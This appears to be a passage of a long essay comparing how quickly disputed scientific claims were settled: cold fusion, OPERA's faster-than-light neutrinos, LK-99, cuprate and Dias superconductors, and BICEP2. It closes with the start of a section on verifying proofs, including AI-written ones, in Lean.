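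That editorial was fair, given what people knew at the time. *Nature*'s coverage a year later is harder to defend. In March 1990 Maddox wrote a "not fond" farewell to cold fusion, and David Lindley, an editor at the journal, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended it sooner. Mockery makes scientists afraid to be seen checking a measurement without giving them any new reason to doubt it.

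*Nature* greatly influenced how others judged the evidence. The historian Melinda Baldwin, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, found that science reporters followed the journal's lead and treated its scepticism as proof that scientists were rejecting the claim. The journal's editor, John Maddox, also had a recent embarrassment to live down. In June 1988 *Nature* had published results by the immunologist Jacques Benveniste that seemed to support homeopathy, and many scientists had criticised the journal for it.

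### Ramsey's preamble

Energy Secretary James Watkins took up Seaborg's suggestion. In a letter dated 17 May (Department of Energy, 1989), he told a physicist that the department had set up a panel to bring the debate to "an early conclusion". The panel's 20 or so members attended a cold fusion conference in Santa Fe, visited six laboratories and held five public meetings. Norman Ramsey of Harvard and John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist at the University of Rochester, chaired the panel.

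The tests the panel reviewed had been expensive. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department's own laboratories had spent about $1 million a month for three or four months (*Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*). The panel used estimates of $30 million for the United States and $40 million for the world in its discussions.

At the last meeting, on 31 October, Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, handed the other members a letter of resignation. He offered to withdraw it if the panel added a preamble he had drafted. Huizenga later wrote that losing a new laureate at that point would have damaged the report, so with three hours left the panel accepted the preamble. In it, the panel said it could not state categorically that anyone had proved or disproved all the claims, because supporters could explain away any null result.

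The other members insisted on keeping a blunt final conclusion that fusion of this kind would contradict half a century of nuclear physics and require an entirely new nuclear process. They also called the evidence for such a process "not persuasive". Ramsey told Physics Today that they had chosen "persuasive" deliberately: "That's not to say it's untrue."

The panel's advice was milder than its reputation suggests. It opposed special funding and new research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through existing programmes. It wanted these experiments to use closed cells and well-characterised palladium, and it wanted groups to exchange materials. In February 1990 an official at the Department of Energy (1990) wrote to Peterson that there were still unexplained results "that we need to understand".

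### A vote inside OPERA

OPERA's physicists had all their data in one place, and they argued about when to let others see it. According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), several of the 30 group leaders wanted more checks before any announcement. The argument grew so heated in early September 2011 that the collaboration held a vote. A majority backed spokesperson Antonio Ereditato's plan to release a preprint and hold seminars before submitting to a journal. About 10 senior members of the roughly 170-person collaboration kept their names off the preprint.

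CERN webcast the seminar on 23 September and invited journalists to send questions by Twitter. Two weeks later, one member estimated that up to half of the collaboration opposed submitting the paper to a journal immediately. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and had not signed the paper, said there were many things outsiders could not check. Ereditato replied that no outsider had yet found a mistake and that the checks could continue in the meantime. OPERA submitted the paper on 17 November, after the short-pulse run had ruled out one possible error.

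Hagner was right about where the fault would be. OPERA's own physicists found the loose connector that winter, and nobody could have spotted it by reading the preprint. But the announcement also prompted others to contribute evidence that the collaboration could not have produced alone, such as Cohen and Glashow's energy-loss argument and ICARUS's search for the missing energy. Matthew Strassler, a theorist at Rutgers University, praised the detective work that found the faults and asked why OPERA had not done it before going public.

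On 16 March 2012 CERN's research director said that OPERA had behaved "with perfect scientific integrity". Two weeks later the collaboration's board held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator. Both men resigned, although Commissariat reported in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that the 55% vote against Ereditato fell short of the 67% needed to remove a spokesperson.

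Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, said that many members thought Ereditato had not made it clear enough that the results were preliminary. CERN's original announcement only partly supports this. Ereditato was cautious, but Autiero said that the team placed "great confidence" in its results. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) quotes a statement in which Ereditato maintained that it was right to publish an "uncomfortable" result and then look for the mistake.

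### Betting on LK-99

Anyone with an internet connection could follow the LK-99 evidence as it came in. *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023), a web forum thread, gives some sense of how quickly the discussion moved. On 29 July a member posted an earlier LK-99 paper that a Korean-language journal had accepted in April and that hardly anyone abroad had noticed. The next day three people prominent in the online discussion spent more than two hours hosting a live audio conversation about the replication attempts. On 1 August members were discussing Griffin's flat-band calculation and a video of a partly levitating flake from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. Andrew Cote, an engineer who works on superconducting magnets, had posted an interpretation of Griffin's paper within an hour of its release.

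People also bet on the outcome. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 40 cents implies that traders put the chance at about 40%. Polymarket and Kalshi ran LK-99 markets with real money, Manifold ran one with play money, and Metaculus collected forecasts without betting.

| When | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
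| 26 July–1 August 2023 | Metaculus: the first independent replication will confirm LK-99 | 10% |
| Peak | Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi | 40s to 50s |
| 28 August 2023 | Prediction markets generally | 5–10% |
| End of 2024 | Metaculus: a peer-reviewed replication will confirm it before 2025 | 0.1% |

The first question, Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), closed as "No" on 1 August, a day after the null result from New Delhi. The odds on Manifold and Polymarket were much higher, partly because any successful replication would count. Some traders may have been betting that at least one group would mistakenly report success.

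*Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, an Astral Codex Ten newsletter post from 31 July 2023, noted that two large prediction markets on LK-99 agreed to within one percentage point and took this as a sign that they were working. Their agreement is weak evidence of that, because traders in both markets were reading the same posts. Four weeks later, *Mantic Monday 8/28/23*, by the same author, called the markets "dumb" and argued that they had followed media hype instead of expert opinion. On Manifold, people with strong forecasting records made the biggest bets against LK-99, while the biggest bets in favour came from people without such records.

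A price of 40% could have been reasonable even though the answer turned out to be no, so the way prices moved is more informative. According to *My current LK99 questions*, the price jumped right after someone on social media promoted Griffin's calculation as a result that would be very unlikely unless LK-99 superconducted, and later crashed. The calculation was much weaker evidence than that. Astral Codex Ten noted that Manifold and Polymarket fell from the high 30s to about 10% in a week after the copper sulphide explanation came out. A reader of the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective defended prediction markets by arguing that anyone who bet against LK-99 made a large profit within weeks. If so, careless traders should eventually run out of money, but that would not have helped anyone who relied on the price on 1 August.

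### The case that physicists dismissed cold fusion too soon

Messinger, Metzler and Price published their criticism of the cold fusion verdict in January 2026. They disclose that Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in a US government programme on the subject, and they call their history "partial" in both senses of the word.

Their main argument comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when deciding how much evidence is enough. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one heart attack victim would be far worse. If cold fusion was real, dismissing it meant losing a cheap, clean source of energy. Price's slogan "Big Bang, Low Bar" means that the more a claim would be worth if true, the less evidence it should need to stay under investigation.

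On this view, the Department of Energy's panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real. Instead, it asked whether there was convincing evidence that cold fusion was real, and found none. Messinger and colleagues found that the panel's report did not mention the consequences of wrongly dismissing cold fusion.

They also object to how cold fusion was dismissed. In principle scientists can always reopen a question, but only if they are willing to listen to the people who want to reopen it. In December 1993 Goodstein watched a friend, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi, tell colleagues in Rome that new experiments had answered Lewis's criticisms. They listened politely and, Goodstein thought, took in none of it. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate, had tried to work out how a metal might cause fusion without first deciding whether it did. He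 resigned from the American Physical Society over what he called the contempt of its journal's reviewers.

### What the cost argument can justify

The argument is easier to assess with numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the effect is real, *q* the chance that another round of research would establish it if it is, *V* its value and *C* the cost of the research. On average, the research is worth paying for if

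*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose that cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, and that another $40 million of research would have a one in ten chance of establishing a real effect. The research is then worthwhile if *p* is above

$40 million ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.0004,

or 1 in 2,500. Somebody who thinks *p* is one in a million should spend no more than $100,000. Both of them accept that a wrong dismissal would be very costly. They disagree about *p*, which depends on the missing neutrons and the null results, so the cost argument cannot replace an assessment of the evidence.

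It also compares cold fusion research only with doing nothing, when the money could have gone to other energy research, some of it much more likely to succeed. A false positive also does harm. Messinger and colleagues concede that if governments had set up large programmes and found nothing, the failure would have hurt the reputation of science.

Their proposed test for the panel is also too strict. As Ramsey's preamble implies, no experiment could provide convincing evidence against an effect that supposedly appears only occasionally. If scientists needed such evidence before moving on, they could never drop a valuable claim of this kind. The panel only decided against building a research centre, which is a much smaller step than declaring the effect impossible. Its support for modest, careful experiments is close to what follows from the cost argument.

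The complaint about ridicule is stronger. Even someone who puts *p* at one in a million can agree that a physicist should be able to spend a year checking without losing colleagues' respect. Cold fusion researchers were not completely isolated. A Toyota subsidiary built Fleischmann and Pons a laboratory in France, and Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to cold fusion and related research. But Goodstein reported that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, and that supporters rarely criticised one another for fear of helping their opponents. Bad experiments therefore went unchallenged, which made it harder for outsiders to find any good ones.

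### Second looks, 2004 to 2019

The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again after some scientists asked it to. James Decker, the deputy director of its Office of Science, told Physics Today for *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* (2004) that he had committed to the review. Eighteen reviewers read a survey by cold fusion researchers, and nine of them also spent a day meeting with some researchers in the field. One-third of the reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions at low energies. Almost all agreed that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Scientific American's *Back to Square One* described the outcome as a repeat of 1989, with the evidence still inconclusive.

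In a more direct test, Google funded about 30 researchers on roughly a dozen projects starting in 2015, and kept the programme confidential until the team reported in *Nature* in 2019. The team found no evidence of cold fusion. It also found it very hard to create the conditions in which cold fusion supposedly happens, such as palladium packed with enough deuterium, and for that reason wrote that the debunking of 1989 was "perhaps premature". Messinger and colleagues object to the team calling its experiments replications because, as in 1989, nobody had a full enough description of the originals.

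The Google results are still better evidence than most of the 1989 tests, because the researchers had years instead of weeks and wanted to find something. The results make a large, easily produced effect even less likely, but they are much weaker evidence against an effect that needs conditions the team never reached.

Google's involvement made the subject more respectable. The European Union gave almost €4 million to one project and €5.7 million to another. In 2023 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, announced about $10 million for eight projects. It asked them to focus on neutrons, gamma rays and other nuclear products, because critics could always attribute a little excess heat to measurement error. The agency wanted a single experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. In Japan, Clean Planet is working with a boiler manufacturer on heaters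 meant to use the effect, and won 1 billion yen from the Tokyo government in 2025. The company has not released a heater that plainly produces more energy than chemistry allows, which would settle the argument.

### A 15% increase in fusion

Curtis Berlinguette, who led the Google-funded team's 2019 paper, published a positive result in *Nature* in August 2025. University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions at a piece of palladium. Some of the ions stick in the metal, and later ones hit them hard enough to fuse. The team let the neutron count level off, then switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium in from the other side. One volt loaded as much deuterium as about 800 atmospheres of pressure would, and fusion increased by an average of 15%.

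The experiment shows that electrochemistry can pack extra deuterium into palladium and that a beam then causes more fusion, because the beam has more deuterium to hit. It does not show that deuterium in palladium fuses without a beam. The team measured neutrons but not heat, so the result is not evidence for or against excess heat. Ball wrote that the experiments "are nothing like those of Fleischmann and Pons".

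The device also produces far less energy than was claimed in Utah. According to Nature Asia (2025), it produces about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input. At 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per fusion, that is roughly 1,700 fusions a second, of which the electrochemistry contributes about 200. The heat claimed in Utah would have required 17 trillion fusions a second in each cubic centimetre of palladium. Jennifer Dionne of Stanford, who was not on the team, told Physics World (*Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025) that people could see the finding as self-evident or as the opposite of what they would expect.

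A second experiment, at the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used much slower ions and got a stranger result. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026) used collision energies from 6.5 down to 0.25 thousand electronvolts (keV). Fusion should become exponentially rarer as the ions slow down, but below about 2 keV it stopped becoming rarer, in both palladium and titanium. At the lowest energies, fusion was more than 10¹⁸ times as frequent as theory predicts for bare nuclei.

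Physicists already knew that electrons in a metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge, which has the same effect as adding energy to the collision. In palladium, electrochemical loading raised this effective extra energy from 0.8 to 1.7 keV. However, constant shielding cannot explain the levelling-off. Karahadian and colleagues suggest that damage near the metal's surface may trap deuterium and strengthen the shielding there.

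The lowest-energy points are based on very few protons. The detector's background was about 0.007 protons an hour, and the weakest signals were 15 times that, or about one proton every ten hours. Runs at these energies lasted 12 to 24 hours, so each would have recorded only one to three protons. The levelling-off is better supported than any single point because it appears across several energies and in both metals, but other laboratories should repeat the measurements with longer runs.

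Karahadian and colleagues also ran the electrochemical cell with the beam off, a setup much closer to that of Fleischmann and Pons, and detected nothing above background. Even the slowest ions in the beam had about 10,000 times the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. In August 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) was offering companies a related technique, mainly as a radiation source that users can turn on and off. It replaces the beam with alpha particles from a radioactive source.

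Messinger and colleagues cite early results from the Davis and Berkeley group as a sign that ARPA-E's programme is succeeding, and think it highly probable that scientists dismissed some interesting science when they rejected cold fusion in 1989. The two beam experiments partly support that. Metals affect fusion rates, possibly by more than anyone expected, and the researchers who found this might have started sooner if the subject had been respectable. But neither experiment supports the claim that a cell with no beam produces useful heat, which is what most physicists rejected in 1989.

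### LK-99 since 2023

LK-99 has had no comparable revival. Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023) closed as "No". A few physicists still work on related compounds, but the 2026 covellite study was about magnetism, not superconductivity. In 2026, the highest superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure was still far below room temperature, and neither Lee and Kim's team nor anyone who used their recipe has persuaded other physicists that a material superconducts at room temperature.

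## Which conditions made fast verification possible

Specialists rejected cold fusion, OPERA's neutrinos and LK-99 within nine months of each claim. These three cases alone don't show whether the same process would accept a true claim, or what slows it down. Superconductivity in copper oxides, reported in 1986, also surprised many specialists but was real. Two other claims failed more slowly: the high-pressure superconductors that Ranga Dias reported in 2020 and 2023, and the gravitational waves that the BICEP2 telescope team reported in 2014.

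### Copper oxides

By 1986 the highest known superconducting temperature had not risen above about 23 K for 13 years. Physicists mostly looked for better superconductors among metals, because most oxides do not conduct electricity. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, tried oxides anyway. Their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (Bednorz and Müller, 1987), describes two years of failure before Bednorz came across a French article about a metallic oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that had been studied as a catalyst. In January 1986 the resistance of one of Bednorz and Müller's samples fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks they had adjusted the composition and heating so that the fall began at 35 K.

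Bednorz and Müller knew that nobody had been able to repeat many earlier reports of this kind, so they looked for other explanations. A change from one metallic state to another seemed unlikely, because a larger current made the drop in resistance begin at a lower temperature, as it would in a mixture of superconducting grains. This was suggestive but not conclusive, since a similar effect in LK-99 turned out to be caused by heating. The Meissner effect would be better evidence, but they had no instrument to measure it until September 1986. They practised on lead, a known superconductor, and then found the effect in the samples whose resistance dropped.

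Their first paper appeared that September, but few people noticed it. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, blame the omission of the magnetic results, the many previous false alarms and the modest title, which began "Possible High Tc Superconductivity". Groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing that already worked on oxides did take it seriously. Paul Chu, who led the Houston group, read the paper on 8 November. According to Chu (2017), in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston*, the group had reproduced the result by its Thanksgiving party, less than three weeks later.

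Chu announced this at a meeting in Boston on 4 December. Koichi Kitazawa then said that a Tokyo group had seen the same effect in both resistance and magnetic measurements, and had identified the compound in the mixture responsible for it. Smaller laboratories could also take part. Brock University's *The first Canadian high-Tc superconductor* describes how three professors in Ontario started work when classes ended for Christmas and had their own confirmation by 22 December.

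The Houston group raised the material's critical temperature to 52 K by compressing it. On 12 January 1987 it measured a Meissner signal at 96 K in one sample, but the next day the signal was gone, and two weeks of further attempts failed to bring it back. On 29 January Maw-Kuen Wu, a former student of Chu's, phoned from Alabama to say that his group had replaced lanthanum with yttrium and got a stable transition at about 93 K. This was above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so that cheap coolant would be enough. Wu took the sample to Houston the next day, and the group there saw both the drop in resistance and the Meissner effect.

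Chu still worried about artefacts, and asked colleagues more than once what besides superconductivity could produce the results. Time reported that Chu also refused to disclose the exact composition before the paper came out on 2 March, in order to protect a patent. Other physicists thought they could guess it and started work. Physics Today describes one researcher who saw about 50 peaks in the material's X-ray pattern, a sign of a messy mixture, and expected the material to be hard to reproduce, but reproducing it took only 48 hours. On 18 March more than 2,000 physicists crowded into a New York meeting room with 1,200 seats for a session that ran from 7:30 p.m. into the early hours. Chu and colleagues write that people accepted the 93 K result because so many laboratories had quickly duplicated it.

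A true claim can be settled with fewer experiments than a false one. Suppose that a competent laboratory reports success 80% of the time if an effect is real and 2% of the time if it is not. One success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by

0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40,

while one failure multiplies them by

0.20 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.20.

Two independent successes multiply the odds by 1,600. It takes five independent failures to lower them by as much.

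### Ranga Dias's superconductors

On 14 October 2020 a team led by Dias, of the University of Rochester, and Ashkan Salamat, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 K (15 °C). The compound needed a pressure of about 260 gigapascals, roughly three-quarters of that in the Earth's core. Physicists reach such pressures by squeezing a tiny sample between two diamonds. According to Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductivity Claim Falls Apart* (2020), the team broke dozens of pairs of diamonds, at $3,000 a pair.

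Few laboratories could attempt this, and those that did could not be sure they had made the same substance. Hydrogen hardly shows up in the usual measurements of crystal structure, so Dias's team did not know the compound's exact formula or how its atoms were arranged. Mikhail Eremets, who had found the first superconductor of this family in 2015, spent half a year trying to reproduce the result. Some of his samples were superconducting, but only up to −73 °C. Alexander Goncharov's group followed the recipe but could not make the material.

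Experiments at these pressures are slow even when nobody suspects the data. Eremets's 2015 discovery that hydrogen sulphide superconducts at 203 K is now widely accepted, but two years after publication, Chu knew of only one outside laboratory that had reproduced the drop in resistance, and it had worked with Eremets.

Critics therefore examined the data. In November 2020 the physicist Jorge Hirsch asked for the raw magnetic measurements, and the team refused. The raw measurements mattered because the team had subtracted the diamond apparatus's own magnetic signal to reveal the sample's. *Standard Superconductivity in Carbonaceous Sulfur Hydride* (Dias and Salamat, 2021) released them about a year later. According to Chemistry World, Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel then concluded that the method described in the paper could not have produced the published curves from those measurements. *Nature*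 retracted the paper on 26 September 2022, almost two years after publication, over the objections of all its authors.

The raw resistance data had still not been released, so James Hamlin, a physicist at the University of Florida, analysed the published graphs in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022). A graph stored as vector graphics contains the coordinates of every plotted point, so a reader can recover the numbers from it. Hamlin found artefacts like those in the magnetic data. Two of the original authors had attributed the magnetic artefacts to background subtraction, but their paper had not mentioned subtracting a background from the resistance data.

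Dias and Salamat published a second claim in *Nature* on 8 March 2023, for lutetium hydride with a little nitrogen. They reported superconductivity at 294 K and only 1 gigapascal, about 260 times less pressure than in their first claim. Many more laboratories could test this, and they did so much faster. Ming, Zhang and colleagues (2023) posted a null result from Nanjing the same month, in *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy*. Their material had almost exactly the same X-ray pattern as Dias's, but they found no superconductivity down to 10 K at pressures up to 6 gigapascals. Their magnetic equipment could have detected it, because it had already detected superconductivity in bismuth.

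The Nanjing group had made its samples by a different method and found nitrogen at only 4 of the 10 spots it checked. In April, *No evidence of superconductivity in the compressed sample* (2023) addressed the first weakness by following the *Nature* recipe, which exposes lutetium foil to hydrogen and nitrogen gas at 65 °C. The product contained the same two main substances as Dias's and did not superconduct. By June, *Anatomy of the band structure of the newest apparent near-ambient superconductor LuH3-xNx* (2023) had listed several more null results.

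In July, Di Peng and colleagues reported in *The near room-temperature upsurge of electrical resistivity* (2023) that they too saw a sharp change in resistance, which they attributed to the material switching between a metal and a poor conductor. Below the temperature of the change, the resistance fell steadily as the material cooled, as it does in ordinary lutetium. Dias's team had subtracted this part of the signal as meaningless background, which made the remaining resistance look like zero.

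Supporters still had two replies to the null results. The team said that about 35% of its samples worked (Banks, 2023, *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions*). At that rate, reducing the odds that the claim was true a hundredfold would take 11 null results, even if the tests never missed a working sample. Russell Hemley's group in Chicago had also measured samples supplied by Dias's team and reported superconductivity at up to 276 K. The laboratories with null results had made their own samples, so they may have made the wrong material.

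A letter from eight of the paper's 11 authors, including Salamat, ended the matter. They asked *Nature* to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 7 November, day 244. Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study* quotes their view that the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the team had measured them and how it had processed the data. Rochester's early inquiries had found no misconduct, but according to The Hindu, a later one concluded that Dias had manipulated data. Dias no longer works at the university.

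Most specialists had reached a judgment before any of this. Peter Armitage, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said that virtually every serious colleague saw the problems with the 2023 paper right away. The retraction dates therefore overstate how long experts were unsure, but not how long it took to establish what had gone wrong.

### BICEP2 and the dust

Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, a process called inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves. These would have left faint swirls, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, reported B-modes in a patch covering about 1% of the sky.

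The swirls were really there, but gravitational waves are not the only thing that can make them. Dust in our own galaxy emits polarised microwaves too. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, 150 gigahertz (GHz), so it had one measurement and two unknowns:

power at 150 GHz = gravitational waves + dust.

Cosmologists can separate the gravitational-wave signal from dust by observing at a second frequency. In the units they use, the gravitational-wave signal is equally strong at every frequency, while dust is much brighter at higher ones. Nearly everything they detect at 353 GHz comes from dust, so they can measure the dust there, scale it down to 150 GHz by a factor known from other parts of the sky, and subtract it.

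The European satellite Planck had mapped the whole sky at 353 GHz, but its team had not yet released the polarisation data for BICEP2's patch. Working without those data, Flauger, Hill and Spergel made four separate estimates of the dust in May. They concluded in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) that dust might account for the entire signal or might leave room for gravitational waves. Mortonson and Seljak concluded more firmly in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014) that dust was the better explanation. Both papers cited slides from a 2013 conference for information about Planck's dust measurements.

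Planck's team released the missing data in September. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis* (2014) noted that the dust was about as strong as the whole BICEP2 signal. The two teams then pooled their measurements, and the following February *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves.

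Critics took about two months to identify the likely mistake and the data that would reveal it. The other nine months were spent waiting for those data and analysing them. Building another BICEP2 would not have saved time, because it would have recorded the same dust. Planck was much less sensitive in that part of the sky, but it observed at the frequency needed to measure the dust.

### Six conditions

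The six cases suggest six conditions that help people test a claim quickly. First, the materials are cheap and easy to get, or a suitable second instrument already exists. Second, the original researchers publish a usable recipe or their data. Third, the effect has a sign that few other things can imitate. Fourth, the effect is supposed to appear every time. Fifth, many skilled people are able and willing to drop other work. Sixth, the original researchers cooperate with the testers.

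| Claim | Materials or second instrument | Recipe or data | Clear sign | Appears every time | Many skilled testers | Authors cooperated | Time to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper oxide (93 K) | yes | after publication | yes | yes | yes | partly | about 2 weeks |
| LK-99 | yes | mostly | partly | implied | yes | partly | 25 days |
| Cold fusion | yes | no | neutrons only | no | yes | partly | 230 days |
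| Dias, 2023 | yes | disputed | no | about 35% | yes | with one group | 244 days |
| OPERA | yes | yes | partly | yes | few with detectors | yes | 259 days |
| BICEP2 | yes | dust data late | no | yes | few with dust data | yes | about 11 months |
| Dias, 2020 | very few | no | no | not stated | few | no | 712 days |

The time for the copper oxide claim runs from publication on 2 March 1987 to the New York meeting, and the times for Dias's claims end at the retractions.

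Dias's two claims come closest to a controlled comparison. The journal and lead authors were the same, and critics made similar complaints about the data. The main difference was the pressure, which was lower by a factor of 260 in the second claim. Outside groups struggled for months with the first claim but posted null results on the second within the month. Copper oxides were even easier to test. *What Tc can teach about superconductivity* notes that high-school students around the world were soon doing experiments with them.

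A second instrument helps only if it does not share the first one's weak point. This is why ICARUS's timing measurement did more to settle the claim that neutrinos travel faster than light than OPERA's own repeat run did.

Vague recipes do little to delay the acceptance of true claims, but they can greatly delay the rejection of false ones. On 22 January 1988 a Japanese newspaper briefly reported superconductivity between 75 and 105 K in a mixture of bismuth, strontium, calcium, copper and oxygen, without giving the proportions or the method. Chu's group reproduced it in three days and reached 114 K. The chemists who tried to copy Fleischmann and Pons from newspaper reports had about as little information, and they failed to reproduce the effect. If an effect is real and robust, a tester who guesses the recipe correctly finds out at once, because the sample works. But a tester who sees no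 effect can't tell whether the claim is false or the guess was wrong.

Effects that come and go cause the same trouble. Physics Today's *There’s Still Some Resistance to Reports of Extra‐High Tc Superconductors* (1994) describes samples that seemed to superconduct above 200 K, then stopped after a few cycles of cooling and warming. Other samples made in the same way often showed nothing. The physicist Robert Dynes called them "leprechauns". An unreliable effect can still be real. The 96 K signal that vanished overnight in Houston came from a compound with the same structure as the stable 93 K superconductor, with lanthanum in place of yttrium. Physicists were right to want a stable sample before believing the signal, but its disappearance didn't prove it was an error.

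Skilled people were available in every case, but they often lacked something only one group could provide. The groups in Tokyo and Houston were quick in 1986 partly because they had kept working on oxides while funding for superconductivity dwindled. A rush also draws attention away from other work. In the summer of 1987, two groups reported superconductivity at 8 K in a bismuth copper oxide. Chu wrote "exciting, more study needed!" on their preprints but did not follow up because he was busy with yttrium. Chu and colleagues think someone could otherwise have found the 110 K version at least half a year earlier.

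Cooperation from the original researchers mattered most when outsiders could not do the whole test alone. Bednorz and Müller sent samples and faxed their latest results to Richard Greene at another IBM laboratory, but a Houston group reproduced their work from the paper. Chu kept the composition of the 93 K compound secret, and the Korean team gave outsiders none of its original LK-99 samples, but neither decision delayed the verdict by much. Resolving the BICEP2 claim, by contrast, depended on two teams agreeing to combine their data.

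In the two fastest cases, copper oxides and LK-99, an outsider with ordinary equipment could carry out the whole test in a few days and trust the answer. In the slower cases, researchers had to wait for a run of CERN's beam, Planck's dust map, Dias's raw data, or a cold fusion cell that worked. The internet may have helped with LK-99, but it can't have been essential, since physicists settled the 93 K superconductor claim just as fast with telephones and fax machines.

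### Limits of the comparison

The table cannot show how much each condition contributes, because it has only seven rows for the 64 possible combinations of six conditions. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Experiments that need rare equipment, for example, also have few skilled testers. The ratings are judgements made after the outcomes were known. It is easy to call the sign of superconductivity in copper oxides clear now that it is known to be genuine.

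The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because all six are famous. Being tested by many laboratories within weeks is likely to make a claim famous, while a claim that nobody tests usually disappears, so famous cases make fast verification seem more common than it is. The Zurich paper attracted little notice for its first two months, and it might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing had been working on something else.

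Famous claims are not always verified quickly either. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. These results enthralled physicists for more than two years, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). The claims came from a leading laboratory and many people wanted to build on them, but physicists reached no quick verdict.

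All six cases also come from physics or closely related chemistry, and three of them concern superconductors. Some of the same people appear in two cases. Chu, for example, confirmed the first copper oxide superconductor in 1986 and co-authored the University of Houston's study of LK-99 in 2023. In this field a sample takes days to make and hours to measure. A claim that a drug prevents heart attacks could meet all six conditions and still take years to test, because researchers have to follow patients for that long to see whether it does.

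## AI-generated proofs and algorithms that a computer can check

Unlike a drug trial, a mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its claim, so anyone who follows every step has verified it. Checking a proof can still be slow. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and concluded only that they were 99% certain it was right.

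### A P ≠ NP proof that lasted a week

A crowd of readers can be much faster, at least when the proof is wrong. On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs in California, emailed colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages that claimed to prove P ≠ NP, which would settle the best-known question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most specialists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody had proved it.

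The manuscript was on the web within two days. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed it on a blog by Richard Lipton of Georgia Tech and collected objections on a wiki.

One objection to Deolalikar's argument was that it also seemed to rule out a quick method for a related problem, *k*-XORSAT, which has one. The argument was about *k*-SAT, in which a computer has to satisfy a long list of conditions, each requiring at least one of *k* things to be true. In hard examples the solutions form many widely separated clusters, and Deolalikar relied on this clustering to show that no quick method exists. The solutions of *k*-XORSAT cluster in the same way. Each of its conditions specifies whether the number of true things must be odd or even, and a computer can solve it quickly by the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations.

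On 12 August, day 6, Lipton's blog published a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used. Immerman wrote that Deolalikar's logical description of quick computation covered only part of P, so the argument could not rule out every quick method. After that, few specialists expected the proof to survive. Deolalikar said a revised version fixed the problems, but no corrected proof ever appeared.

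A true claim about a superconductor takes fewer tests to settle than a false one. The reverse holds for written proofs, because a reader can reject a proof after finding one fatal gap but has to read all of it to confirm that it is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with software that checks them. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that mathematicians have used Lean and similar software to check the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

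Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

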